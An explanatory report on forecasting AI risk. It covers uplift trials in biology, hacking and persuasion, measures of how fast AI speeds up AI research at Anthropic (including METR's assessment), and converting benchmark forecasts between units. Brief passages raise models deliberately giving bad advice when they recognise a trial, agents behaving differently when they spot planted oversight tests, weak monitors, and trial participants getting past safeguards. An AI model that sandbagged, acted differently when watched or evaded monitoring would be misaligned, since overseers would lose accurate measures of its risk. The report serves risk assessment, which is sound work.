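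Other laboratory evidence points the other way. According to Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI access. The institute said in December 2025 that it aimed to release more of this work. Until it reports effect sizes and uncertainty intervals, forecasters can give the finding only limited weight, but the finding is a reason not to treat Active Site's result as conclusive.

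### Cybersecurity

The institute also commissioned a trial on hacking from RAND, a research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people, half of them with AI tools, attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 percentage points for technically skilled people. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

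Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and skilled people did so 1.4 times faster. Neither speedup was statistically significant, and both figures exclude everyone who failed. Unlike Active Site, RAND left the models' safeguards in place. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40 percent of that group had to ask at least three more times.

RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of the same challenges on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process hung. The trial's participants had mostly failed after spending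 up to eight hours with chatbots.

The trial was a fair test of chatbots from the summer of 2025. But Opus 4.6 came out in February, the month after the trial ended, so the result was out of date before it was published. Sperisen and colleagues caution that the challenges had no defenders who might notice an intruder, and that AI may also be helping defenders.

| Trial | Participants | Models | Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
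|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, biology laboratory | 153 novices | Mid-2025, filters off | Internet | Risk ratio 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues, biology on a computer | 57 novices | Early to mid-2025 | Internet | Odds ratio 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| UK AI Security Institute, protocol writing | Non-experts | Frontier models, by late 2025 | Internet | Odds ratio 4.7 | 2.8 to 7.9 |
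| Aguirre and colleagues, hacking | 157 novices and technical users | 2025, safeguards on | No AI | +18 points for novices, +5 for technical users (easiest attack) | Estimates mostly not significant |

### Persuasion, where the outcome can be real

Researchers can't let volunteers cause real harm in a trial, but they can let them give money to charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study released in June 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used donations as its outcome. Each of 2,888 people had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or with a chatbot that discussed something unrelated. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

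Compared with the unrelated chat, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The model was therefore more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the fundraisers' effect might have been close to zero. The difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) is estimated much more precisely. The participants gave real money, so the result doesn't rely on a stand-in task for giving, although parting with a £1 bonus is easier than parting with savings.

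The study compares a model with a person, whereas an uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who don't. It shows what a campaign or a fraudster might gain by replacing staff with a model. It also shows how much the model's advantage depends on the conditions. In an earlier experiment on political opinions, the model had a 4.1-point advantage over coached champion debaters. When the researchers limited the model to human writing speed and message length, the advantage fell to zero (−1.7 to 1.6).

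The timing of the measurement matters as much. About four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers offered people a new chance to donate and detected no remaining effect from either the model or the fundraisers. The model's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. A forecast about persuasion therefore has to include the time between the conversation and the measurement. For fraud, the immediate effect is what matters, because a fraudster needs the money only once.

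### Why uplift is hard to forecast

The first difficulty is that trials take a long time. Luca Righetti, who helped run Active Site's trial, wrote for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and the results appeared six months after the last session. A forecaster who wants to extend a trend in uplift needs several comparable trials, but each new one may use different tasks, people and software. A forecast of uplift also can't resolve unless somebody runs the trial.

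Righetti says nobody yet knows whether trials that use stand-in tasks overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect. Frontier Model Forum points out that trials remove obstacles a real attacker would face, such as getting into a laboratory and obtaining materials. This makes success look too easy. But Active Site's volunteers could work only in four-hour sessions and without help from colleagues, while a determined attacker might have months and an experienced friend.

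Uplift could also rise a good deal without any change to the model if people learn to ask better questions or trust the right answers. In Active Site's trial, 40 percent of the people with models never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat novices who had access to them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent and novices with models scored 25.3 percent.

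Safeguards can reduce uplift, but their effect varies. Refusals slowed many people in RAND's trial, while 89.6 percent of the novices with models in Zhang and colleagues' study reported no difficulty getting past safeguards. Forecasters should state whether an uplift estimate is for a model with or without safeguards. A company needs the estimate without safeguards to decide whether they are necessary, and the estimate with them to decide whether they work.

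### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

Since no one can run a large trial for every model, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores, which are available within days. They would fit a formula to the results of past trials:

predicted uplift ratio = constant + β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + …

Each score comes from a different benchmark, and each β is how much the uplift ratio rises when that score rises by one point. The proposal has a separate formula for each danger, with biology exam scores in one and exploit-writing test scores in another. A company would enter a new model's scores and run a new trial only if the predicted uplift passed a set level, or as an occasional check.

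Suppose three older models scored 40, 60 and 70 percent on a biology benchmark, and trials of them found uplift ratios of 1.3, 1.8 and 2.0. On the best-fitting line, the ratio rises by about 0.24 for every 10 points. A new model that scores 85 percent would have a predicted ratio of 2.4, which the company could compare with its threshold on the day it finished testing.

The method can fail when the benchmark has a maximum score. In the same example, the predicted ratio is only 2.7 even at a perfect score, so no model could trigger an alarm set at the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration. An index with no maximum would avoid this ceiling, but forecasts would still require extending the line beyond the models used in trials.

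There is also very little data for fitting the formula. Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of published trials lists nine uplift ratios from five trials, all in biology and none for cyberattack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 for planning how to acquire a weapon in the trial Anthropic published with the model, but 1.5 in a later trial on the same kind of task. The difference was much smaller between Claude Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.5, which had ratios of 1.82 and 1.97 in another set of trials, on reconstructing a virus. With so much noise and so few trials, a formula with three or four benchmarks could fit the existing results perfectly and still fail to predict new ones.

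More trials would reduce that problem, but they wouldn't help if the link between scores and uplift depends on the task. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models of that generation gave novices a large advantage on computer tasks, but Active Site detected no advantage in completed laboratory work. A formula fitted to the computer tasks would have predicted far too much uplift in the laboratory.

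The opposite error is more dangerous, and RAND's two studies show how it could happen. A formula calibrated on people using chatbots would have reflected how often they had trouble copying commands, misunderstood advice or gave up. Agents that do the work themselves remove those problems. The formula might have predicted a modest gain from the higher benchmark scores of early 2026, even though a novice could now hand the whole task to an agent. A safety team should discard the old calibration whenever the way people use models changes, and check the formula against trials it was not fitted to.

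One alternative is to ask experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) starts from an estimate of risk with little or no AI, then asks cybersecurity experts to judge how given benchmark scores would change each part of it and to give a confidence interval for each judgement. This method can be used where there are no trials. But experts were among those who expected a 15-point gain in Active Site's laboratory, so their intervals should probably be wide.

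Another approach is to learn why a model helps. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 experimental conditions. Counting a new model's claims is much quicker than recruiting thousands of people for another trial. However, the pattern comes from conversations about political opinions, and earlier research found that dense information was less effective at moving people to act. Vaccaro and colleagues want similar explanations for dangerous tasks, which would show what has to stay the same for an old trial to remain useful.

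### How uplift does on the four tests

Uplift fits the developers' lower biological thresholds better than any other unit, because those thresholds describe a model helping people. It fits a cyberattack threshold less well when the concern is a model that can carry out an attack without a skilled person. In that case, testing the agent alone is cheaper and measures the danger more directly.

The maximum possible risk ratio depends on how often people succeed without the model. If 5 percent already succeed, the ratio can't exceed 20, and if half succeed, it can't exceed 2. A trial also can't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones when everyone with a model succeeds, or when the task is so hard that nobody does, as nearly happened in RAND's harder attacks. Good trials therefore record intermediate steps as well as final success. Finding a comparison group that doesn't use AI will also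 get harder as AI spreads into ordinary tools. In 2025, 4 of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI.

A developer can't easily train a model to seem useless to 150 trial participants without making it less useful, though a model that recognised the trial could deliberately give bad advice. The people who design the trial can manipulate the result more easily. A company that would rather not pay for safeguards could choose a very hard task, recruit 20 people, find no significant difference and call its model safe. Publishing the trial plan beforehand, as Active Site did, helps prevent this. Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the effect is smaller than a limit fixed in advance. The upper end of Active Site's interval was 2.62, so its result would pass the test with a limit of five but fail with a limit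 of two.

Lead time is the weakest point of this approach. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model, and tightening safeguards if a trial finds more uplift than expected. This is reasonable if the model stays on its developer's servers and a few months of extra risk are tolerable, but it fails for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back. Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before any trial shows they are needed, since recent filters for biological and chemical weapons probably took months to develop. A safety team following this advice would start building safeguards when benchmark scores begin to rise, and use the next trial to decide how strict they must be.

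## Forecasting the acceleration of AI research

A safety team that times its safeguards by a trend in test scores assumes that the trend will hold. That assumption fails if AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Research acceleration is the factor by which they speed it up, and all three developers' frameworks have a threshold stated roughly in this unit. Forecasts of research acceleration are easy to misread because "AI makes research twice as fast" can refer to at least four quantities.

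### Four kinds of speed-up

Take a researcher who spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half planning experiments and interpreting results. An AI tool makes the coding ten times faster and doesn't help with the rest. The 20 hours of coding shrink to 2, so the week's work takes 22 hours, and 40 ÷ 22 is about 1.8. The general formula is

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

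where *s* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *k* is the factor by which it does so. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Speed-up on one task (coding) | 10 times |
| Speed-up of the researcher | 1.8 times |
| Share of research work done by AI | Up to 50% |
| Speed-up of AI progress as a whole | About 1.4 times |

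The last row is lower because research also needs computing power for experiments. It uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Kwa (2026) quotes in a personal note published by METR:

speed-up of progress = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power does not increase, the result is 1.8^0.55, or about 1.4. The share in the third row is the vaguest of the four, because AI may have typed all the code while the researcher decided what to build and spent two hours supervising.

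The 1.8 figure also depends on the researcher keeping the same mix of work. People who can code faster usually write more code, for example by running extra experiments instead of thinking longer about which one to run. Kwa models this with a standard economic formula, research output = code^β × other work^(1−β), where β is the share of time spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and the researcher still codes for 20 hours a week, code output rises tenfold and research output rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The same tenfold speed-up in coding can therefore make a researcher 1.8 or 3.2 times as fast, depending on how well extra code substitutes for other work.

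### From lines of code to the pace of progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa applies the formula to this increase and gets the square root of eight, or 2.83. The result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about substitution. The eightfold rise also rules out a strict bottleneck. If every piece of code needed its usual amount of thinking, researchers who no longer spent any time coding could at most double their thinking time, and therefore their code output.

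These estimates assume that a line of code is as useful as before. In a METR trial in 2025, developers' finished changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in output is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Researchers also produce code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa settles on about 2.5 from coding help alone. By Greenblatt's rule, that would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" a doubling.

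Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward and asks how much faster researchers must be if overall progress has doubled. In a normal year, training compute and better algorithms each contribute a factor of three, for a ninefold gain. If compute still only triples, reaching the 81-fold gain in the earlier example requires a 27-fold gain from algorithms, or three normal years of algorithmic progress.

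Cotra puts this factor at 2 to 3. Labour and experiments matter about equally in this simple model, and only labour has sped up, so Cotra squares the factor to get a labour speed-up of 4 to 9. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's guess for today's labour speed-up to about 10, as if each researcher did ten days' work in one day. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

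Greenblatt's rule gives a much smaller speed-up of 3.5 for a doubling. Much of the gap arises because the two estimates double different quantities. If algorithmic progress has to triple, as in the example, the same rule gives a speed-up of 7.4. A forecast that "research will be twice as fast" could therefore mean that researchers work twice as fast or ten times as fast.

### Why the developer trials stopped working

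A randomised trial, like those used to study misuse, is the most direct way to measure the speed-up on a task. METR ran one between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). METR's list of likely causes included the developers' experience with their projects, which averaged five years, and the size of those projects, which averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. It also included the AI's unreliability, as developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions.

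The models in that trial are long out of date, but the developers' beliefs are still instructive. They predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent. AI had actually increased their time, so the later estimate was off by almost 40 percentage points.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing from the data.

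Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline. The timings became unreliable because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

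A reanalysis gives some support to METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 percent across all tasks, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers could partly predict where AI would help, the tasks they held back probably had larger gains than those they submitted.

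This selection effect gets worse as models improve. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, six of them would take 9 hours each and four would take 2 hours each, so the total would fall from 100 hours to 62. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, it measures a saving of 10 percent instead of 38 percent.

A year later, better models do those four tasks in 1 hour each and three more in 2 hours each. The total falls to 37 hours, a true saving of 63 percent. The developer holds back all seven tasks, and the remaining three still show a saving of 10 percent. The trial therefore does not detect that the developer went from 1.6 to 2.7 times as fast over the year. If the saving grows further, the developer stops taking part and there is no measurement. This is the worst time for a safety team to lose the measurement, because a flat result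 looks like evidence that AI is not speeding up research.

METR is considering several changes to fix its experiments. Shorter experiments with higher pay would persuade more people to work without AI. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks would stop them from choosing which ones to submit. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, but more developers would then refuse to join. None of these designs works if METR can no longer persuade skilled people to work without AI at a reasonable cost.

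### Surveys of researchers

Surveys don't require finding people who will work without AI, but they rely on self-assessment. METR (2026) asked engineers and researchers how AI tools had changed their work. Their median answers were that they worked three times as fast but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. When asked the same question about different dates, they estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The trend may be more reliable than the estimates themselves if people exaggerate by about the same amount each time.

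In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate of a fourfold productivity gain from AI. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers working four times as fast would have made progress about 2.1 times as fast, enough to cross the company's threshold. Yet Anthropic said in April that it was well short of that threshold. Either the staff overestimated or they meant something other than the speed of their research. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked the company to define its terms precisely and suggested that a third party run the surveys.

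METR (2026) similarly criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its too-small sample, overly coarse questions and poor framing, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about risk.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company's internal records can show acceleration without anyone having to stop using AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of such records so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

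METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with clear right answers) about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Press coverage tended to omit the restriction to well-specified tasks. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the company as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

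The main public evidence is Anthropic's own capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The 1.9 figure also assumes that the index's steps are equal, which is as uncertain here as it is for Epoch AI's index.

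Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could read the chart as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. Adding recent internal models rules out that reading and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who track only released models would therefore detect an acceleration later than the company could.

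METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

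Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers, which is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose when they depended on redacted material. It also warned that much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can argue about the 1.9 figure, but they have to trust METR on how much of it is due to AI and whether it will continue. METR's independence makes its conclusion considerably more credible than a company's own announcement, but another evaluator can't repeat the analysis from the public version.

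The estimate was also higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### A threshold met by expectation

Zinner describes two ways to meet Anthropic's research threshold. The first is a single model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, either observed or expected. The policy compares that pace both with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It also distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

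Anthropic had been close to this threshold for months. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The measurement was far too imprecise to separate 1.97 from 2, so the public wording suggested a larger margin than the company had.

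On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical report published with the model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the whole research staff. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, the company said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

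Both statements can be true because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the company's whole research effort. But a forecaster who predicted that "Claude will cross the research threshold in November" would have to argue about whether the forecast came true.

Letting a company meet a threshold by expecting an acceleration addresses a weakness of this unit. A benchmark trend shows that research has sped up only after the faster research has produced a better model. Anthropic admitted in its filing of 2 November that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards. However, outsiders cannot check an expectation. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and the redactions in METR's assessment covered forecasts of future models' results. Investors may welcome news of rapid progress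 and regulators may not, so the company has reasons both to overstate and to understate the acceleration it expects.

The consequences of crossing the threshold are only partly automatic. Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to adopting those on its own.

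### Three measures that companies could publish

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed metrics that would let outsiders follow research inside AI companies. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the first measurement of AI's share.

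The share of research work that AI leads depends on what counts as a piece of work. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 pieces a month and AI leads 26 of them. If staff then ask AI for 50 minor extras that nobody would have done by hand, AI leads 76 of 150, or 51 percent, although the important work is unchanged. A company that wanted a low figure could have an employee approve each plan and count the project as led by a human. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog raised the more basic objection that such shares ignore how AI changes the work a company chooses to do. A share also can't be converted directly into a speed-up, because AI could lead half the projects and leave the pace unchanged if the other half held everything up.

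Measures of oversight have a similar problem. A company could report that it reviews 99 percent of its agents' actions even if the reviewer is a weak automated monitor that approves nearly everything, or if the unreviewed 1 percent includes changes to the monitoring software. Planting harmful actions among ordinary ones and measuring how many the reviewers catch would be a better test, but agents that recognise the planted cases could behave differently in real ones.

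Computing power is easier to count, but companies have to label its uses. A training run that teaches a model to find security flaws could be recorded as safety research or as capability research. If governments limited the computing power spent on capabilities, companies would probably relabel some of their work before changing it.

Outside inspectors could reduce all three problems by checking the definitions and sampling the records. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would need the right to disclose publicly any change in how the company counts, even if the underlying data stayed confidential.

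### Acceleration in the laboratory and in society

Some people who accept that AI research is accelerating still consider this a poor guide to how fast society will change, because they think that depends mainly on how quickly people and organisations adopt the technology. The formula for the researcher's week illustrates their reasoning. Suppose a new diagnostic system takes six months of research and four years of approval, installation and training. Doubling the speed of research shortens the total from 4.5 years to 4.25, so the system reaches patients only 1.06 times as fast.

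This is a good reason not to forecast economic growth or unemployment from a doubling at Anthropic. It is much less reassuring about misuse or loss of control, because a criminal doesn't need regulatory approval, and neither does a company that uses a new model only for its own research. The argument would also weaken if AI began to do the slow work, such as preparing applications for approval, though AI couldn't shorten a patient trial that must last two years.

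### How research acceleration does on the four tests

The speed-up of overall progress tracks the developers' research thresholds almost by definition, while a single task can speed up greatly when overall progress has hardly changed. A measure of overall speed-up can still miss part of the danger if it counts only AI's contribution. Kwa considers a company whose computing power grows eightfold in two years while AI speeds up its researchers 3.5 times. Progress would be about five times as fast, but AI's contribution alone would only just have doubled its speed.

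A speed-up has no upper limit, so it can outgrow the measures used to track it. AI's share of research cannot exceed 100 percent, trials run out of people who will work without AI, and an index needs new benchmarks to keep measuring progress. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they improved rapidly.

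A serious weakness is that the company can game this measure, because it controls both the data and the definitions. The choice of baseline can change the result as much as a year of progress. For example, a pace of 28 index points a year is double a baseline of 14 but only 1.4 times a baseline of 20. The company should therefore fix the baseline in advance, preferably with an outside evaluator.

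The main reason to measure acceleration is that it brings forward the dates in every other forecast. Suppose a risk threshold is 28 index points away, the old pace is 14 points a year, and safeguards take 12 months to build. The safety team appears to have a year before it must start building. If the pace doubles today, it must start immediately. If it notices the doubling only after six months and starts then, the safeguards will be half finished when models reach the threshold. A team that waits for a proven change in the trend will often be too late, so it should begin the slowest safeguards when early signs such as code output and internal model scores start to rise together.

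## Converting a forecast from one unit to another

Few risk thresholds are stated in index points, so a safety team that has forecast when the index will reach some level still has to work out what models at that level can do. This conversion adds its own error, which can be larger than the error in the trend.

### Forecasting a rating, then the target

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used two steps to forecast three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that work through a task with tools. They began by fitting a straight line to the Chatbot Arena ratings of leading models:

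rating = *c* × release date + *d*

Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from ratings to scores on the benchmark they cared about:

score = σ(*e* × rating + *f*)

The line uses only models that led the field at release, but the curve uses every model with a score. The method is useful mainly because a new benchmark may have results for only a dozen or so models, too few for a reliable trend over time, while the ratings go back much further.

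Pimpale and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six established benchmarks. The typical error for leading models was 12.5 percentage points when they predicted scores directly from release date, and 9.5 when they used Elo ratings as an intermediate step. Replacing the ratings with a summary of scores on other benchmarks, much like an index, reduced the error to 8.2. But when they started from training compute instead of release date, adding Elo as an intermediate step increased the error from 11.9 points to 19.7. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

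In February 2025 they published these forecasts:

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple software | January 2026, best public software | Date of a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is expert level) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

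Anthropic reported 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was still among the best scores in January. The forecast of 87 percent was therefore about 6 points too high, or roughly three months early on its own curve. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method ignored the gains from reasoning models. It may have overshot because their curve rises to 100 percent, a score that may be impossible on a benchmark with some faulty problems.

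Each target needs its own conversion curve. For example, a version of GPT-5 mini that Epoch AI lists with an index score of 142 solves 78 percent of one set of competition mathematics problems but only 19 percent of FrontierMath.

### How the errors combine

Suppose a company will add safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of simulated attacks, and results so far suggest that this happens at an index score of 182. Epoch AI's trend stood at 168 in mid-November 2026 and rises by 14 points a year, so it reaches 182 in November 2027. The numbers here are invented, except for the trend.

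The date at which the index reaches 182 is uncertain by 4 months (one standard deviation). The level at which models can complete half the attacks is uncertain by 8 points, which take 8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months at the current pace. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

combined uncertainty = √(4² + 6.9²) ≈ 8 months

There is therefore about a two-thirds chance that models cross the threshold between March 2027 and July 2028. The mapping contributes three-quarters of the variance. Halving the uncertainty about the mapping would reduce the total uncertainty to about 5 months, compared with about 7 months from halving the uncertainty about the index date. If the company can afford only one more study, it should run the attack tests on more models instead of refining the index trend.

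The errors may not be independent. A new training method could make the index rise faster and also make models better at attacks than their index scores suggest. Both errors would then bring the date forward, by about 11 months in total.

An 8-point error in the mapping is realistic. By the rule that 5 index points double the time horizon, Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 5 points above GPT-5, should have had a horizon of about 4.6 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, which is 1.4 doublings higher, or 7 index points. Some of that difference may be noise, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is wide.

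The mapping is least reliable when no model can do the target task yet. Ho and colleagues think their index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve. A forecast based on such a benchmark would then predict too late a date, which is the more dangerous error. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues more generally that extrapolation works for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level and fails for tasks it can't do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table of AI capabilities that omits programming, mathematics and reading comprehension. He proposes reasoning instead from the computing power and data that a human brain needs for a task, but this gives very wide ranges.

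A specific ability can also jump while the index rises smoothly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models suddenly getting much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A curve fitted to earlier scores would not have predicted that improvement.

### How well the index predicts time horizons

Ho and colleagues tested one conversion directly. They took the models with METR time horizons, chose about 60 percent of them at random, and fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon:

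time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

*C* is capability in the paper's original units. The formula gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, which METR estimated at about 4 minutes, and 3 hours for GPT-5, which METR estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On the models left out of the fit, the formula accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85).

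Single benchmarks mostly did worse. Among the 18 with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. The R² for SWE-bench Verified was negative, so guessing the average horizon every time would have been more accurate than predicting it from the benchmark, even though the benchmark and the horizon both concern software. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

An R² of 0.85 still allows large errors, because horizons vary so much. If their standard deviation is 3 doublings, the part the index doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 3 × √0.15, or 1.2 doublings. That is a factor of 2.2 in hours and almost five months of progress at four months per doubling. The index and the horizon would also be correlated simply because both rise with time. A stricter test would compare models of about the same age, since a safety team usually wants to know about the latest ones.

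Conversions are still useful when a measurement is missing. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* converts the company's own index to a time horizon, using index values the analyst read off a published chart. It reports an R² above 0.99 and predicts a 50 percent horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. METR had published no horizon for that model by August, so the prediction was a reasonable stopgap. But the close fit comes from one company's models and may not hold for another's.

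### What agreement between units is worth

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats separate trends as checks on each other, so that confidence rises when they converge and falls when they diverge. Convergence should raise confidence more when the trends have separate sources of error. Suppose two forecasts each have an error of 6 months. If the errors are independent, the average has an error of 4.2 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the error only to 5.7 months.

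The best-known case of agreement between measures is the 2024 speed-up, which Epoch AI found in three of four measures, but not in WeirdML. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results. For the three measures that sped up, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with progress two to three times as fast among reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

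WeirdML may differ because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a speed-up.

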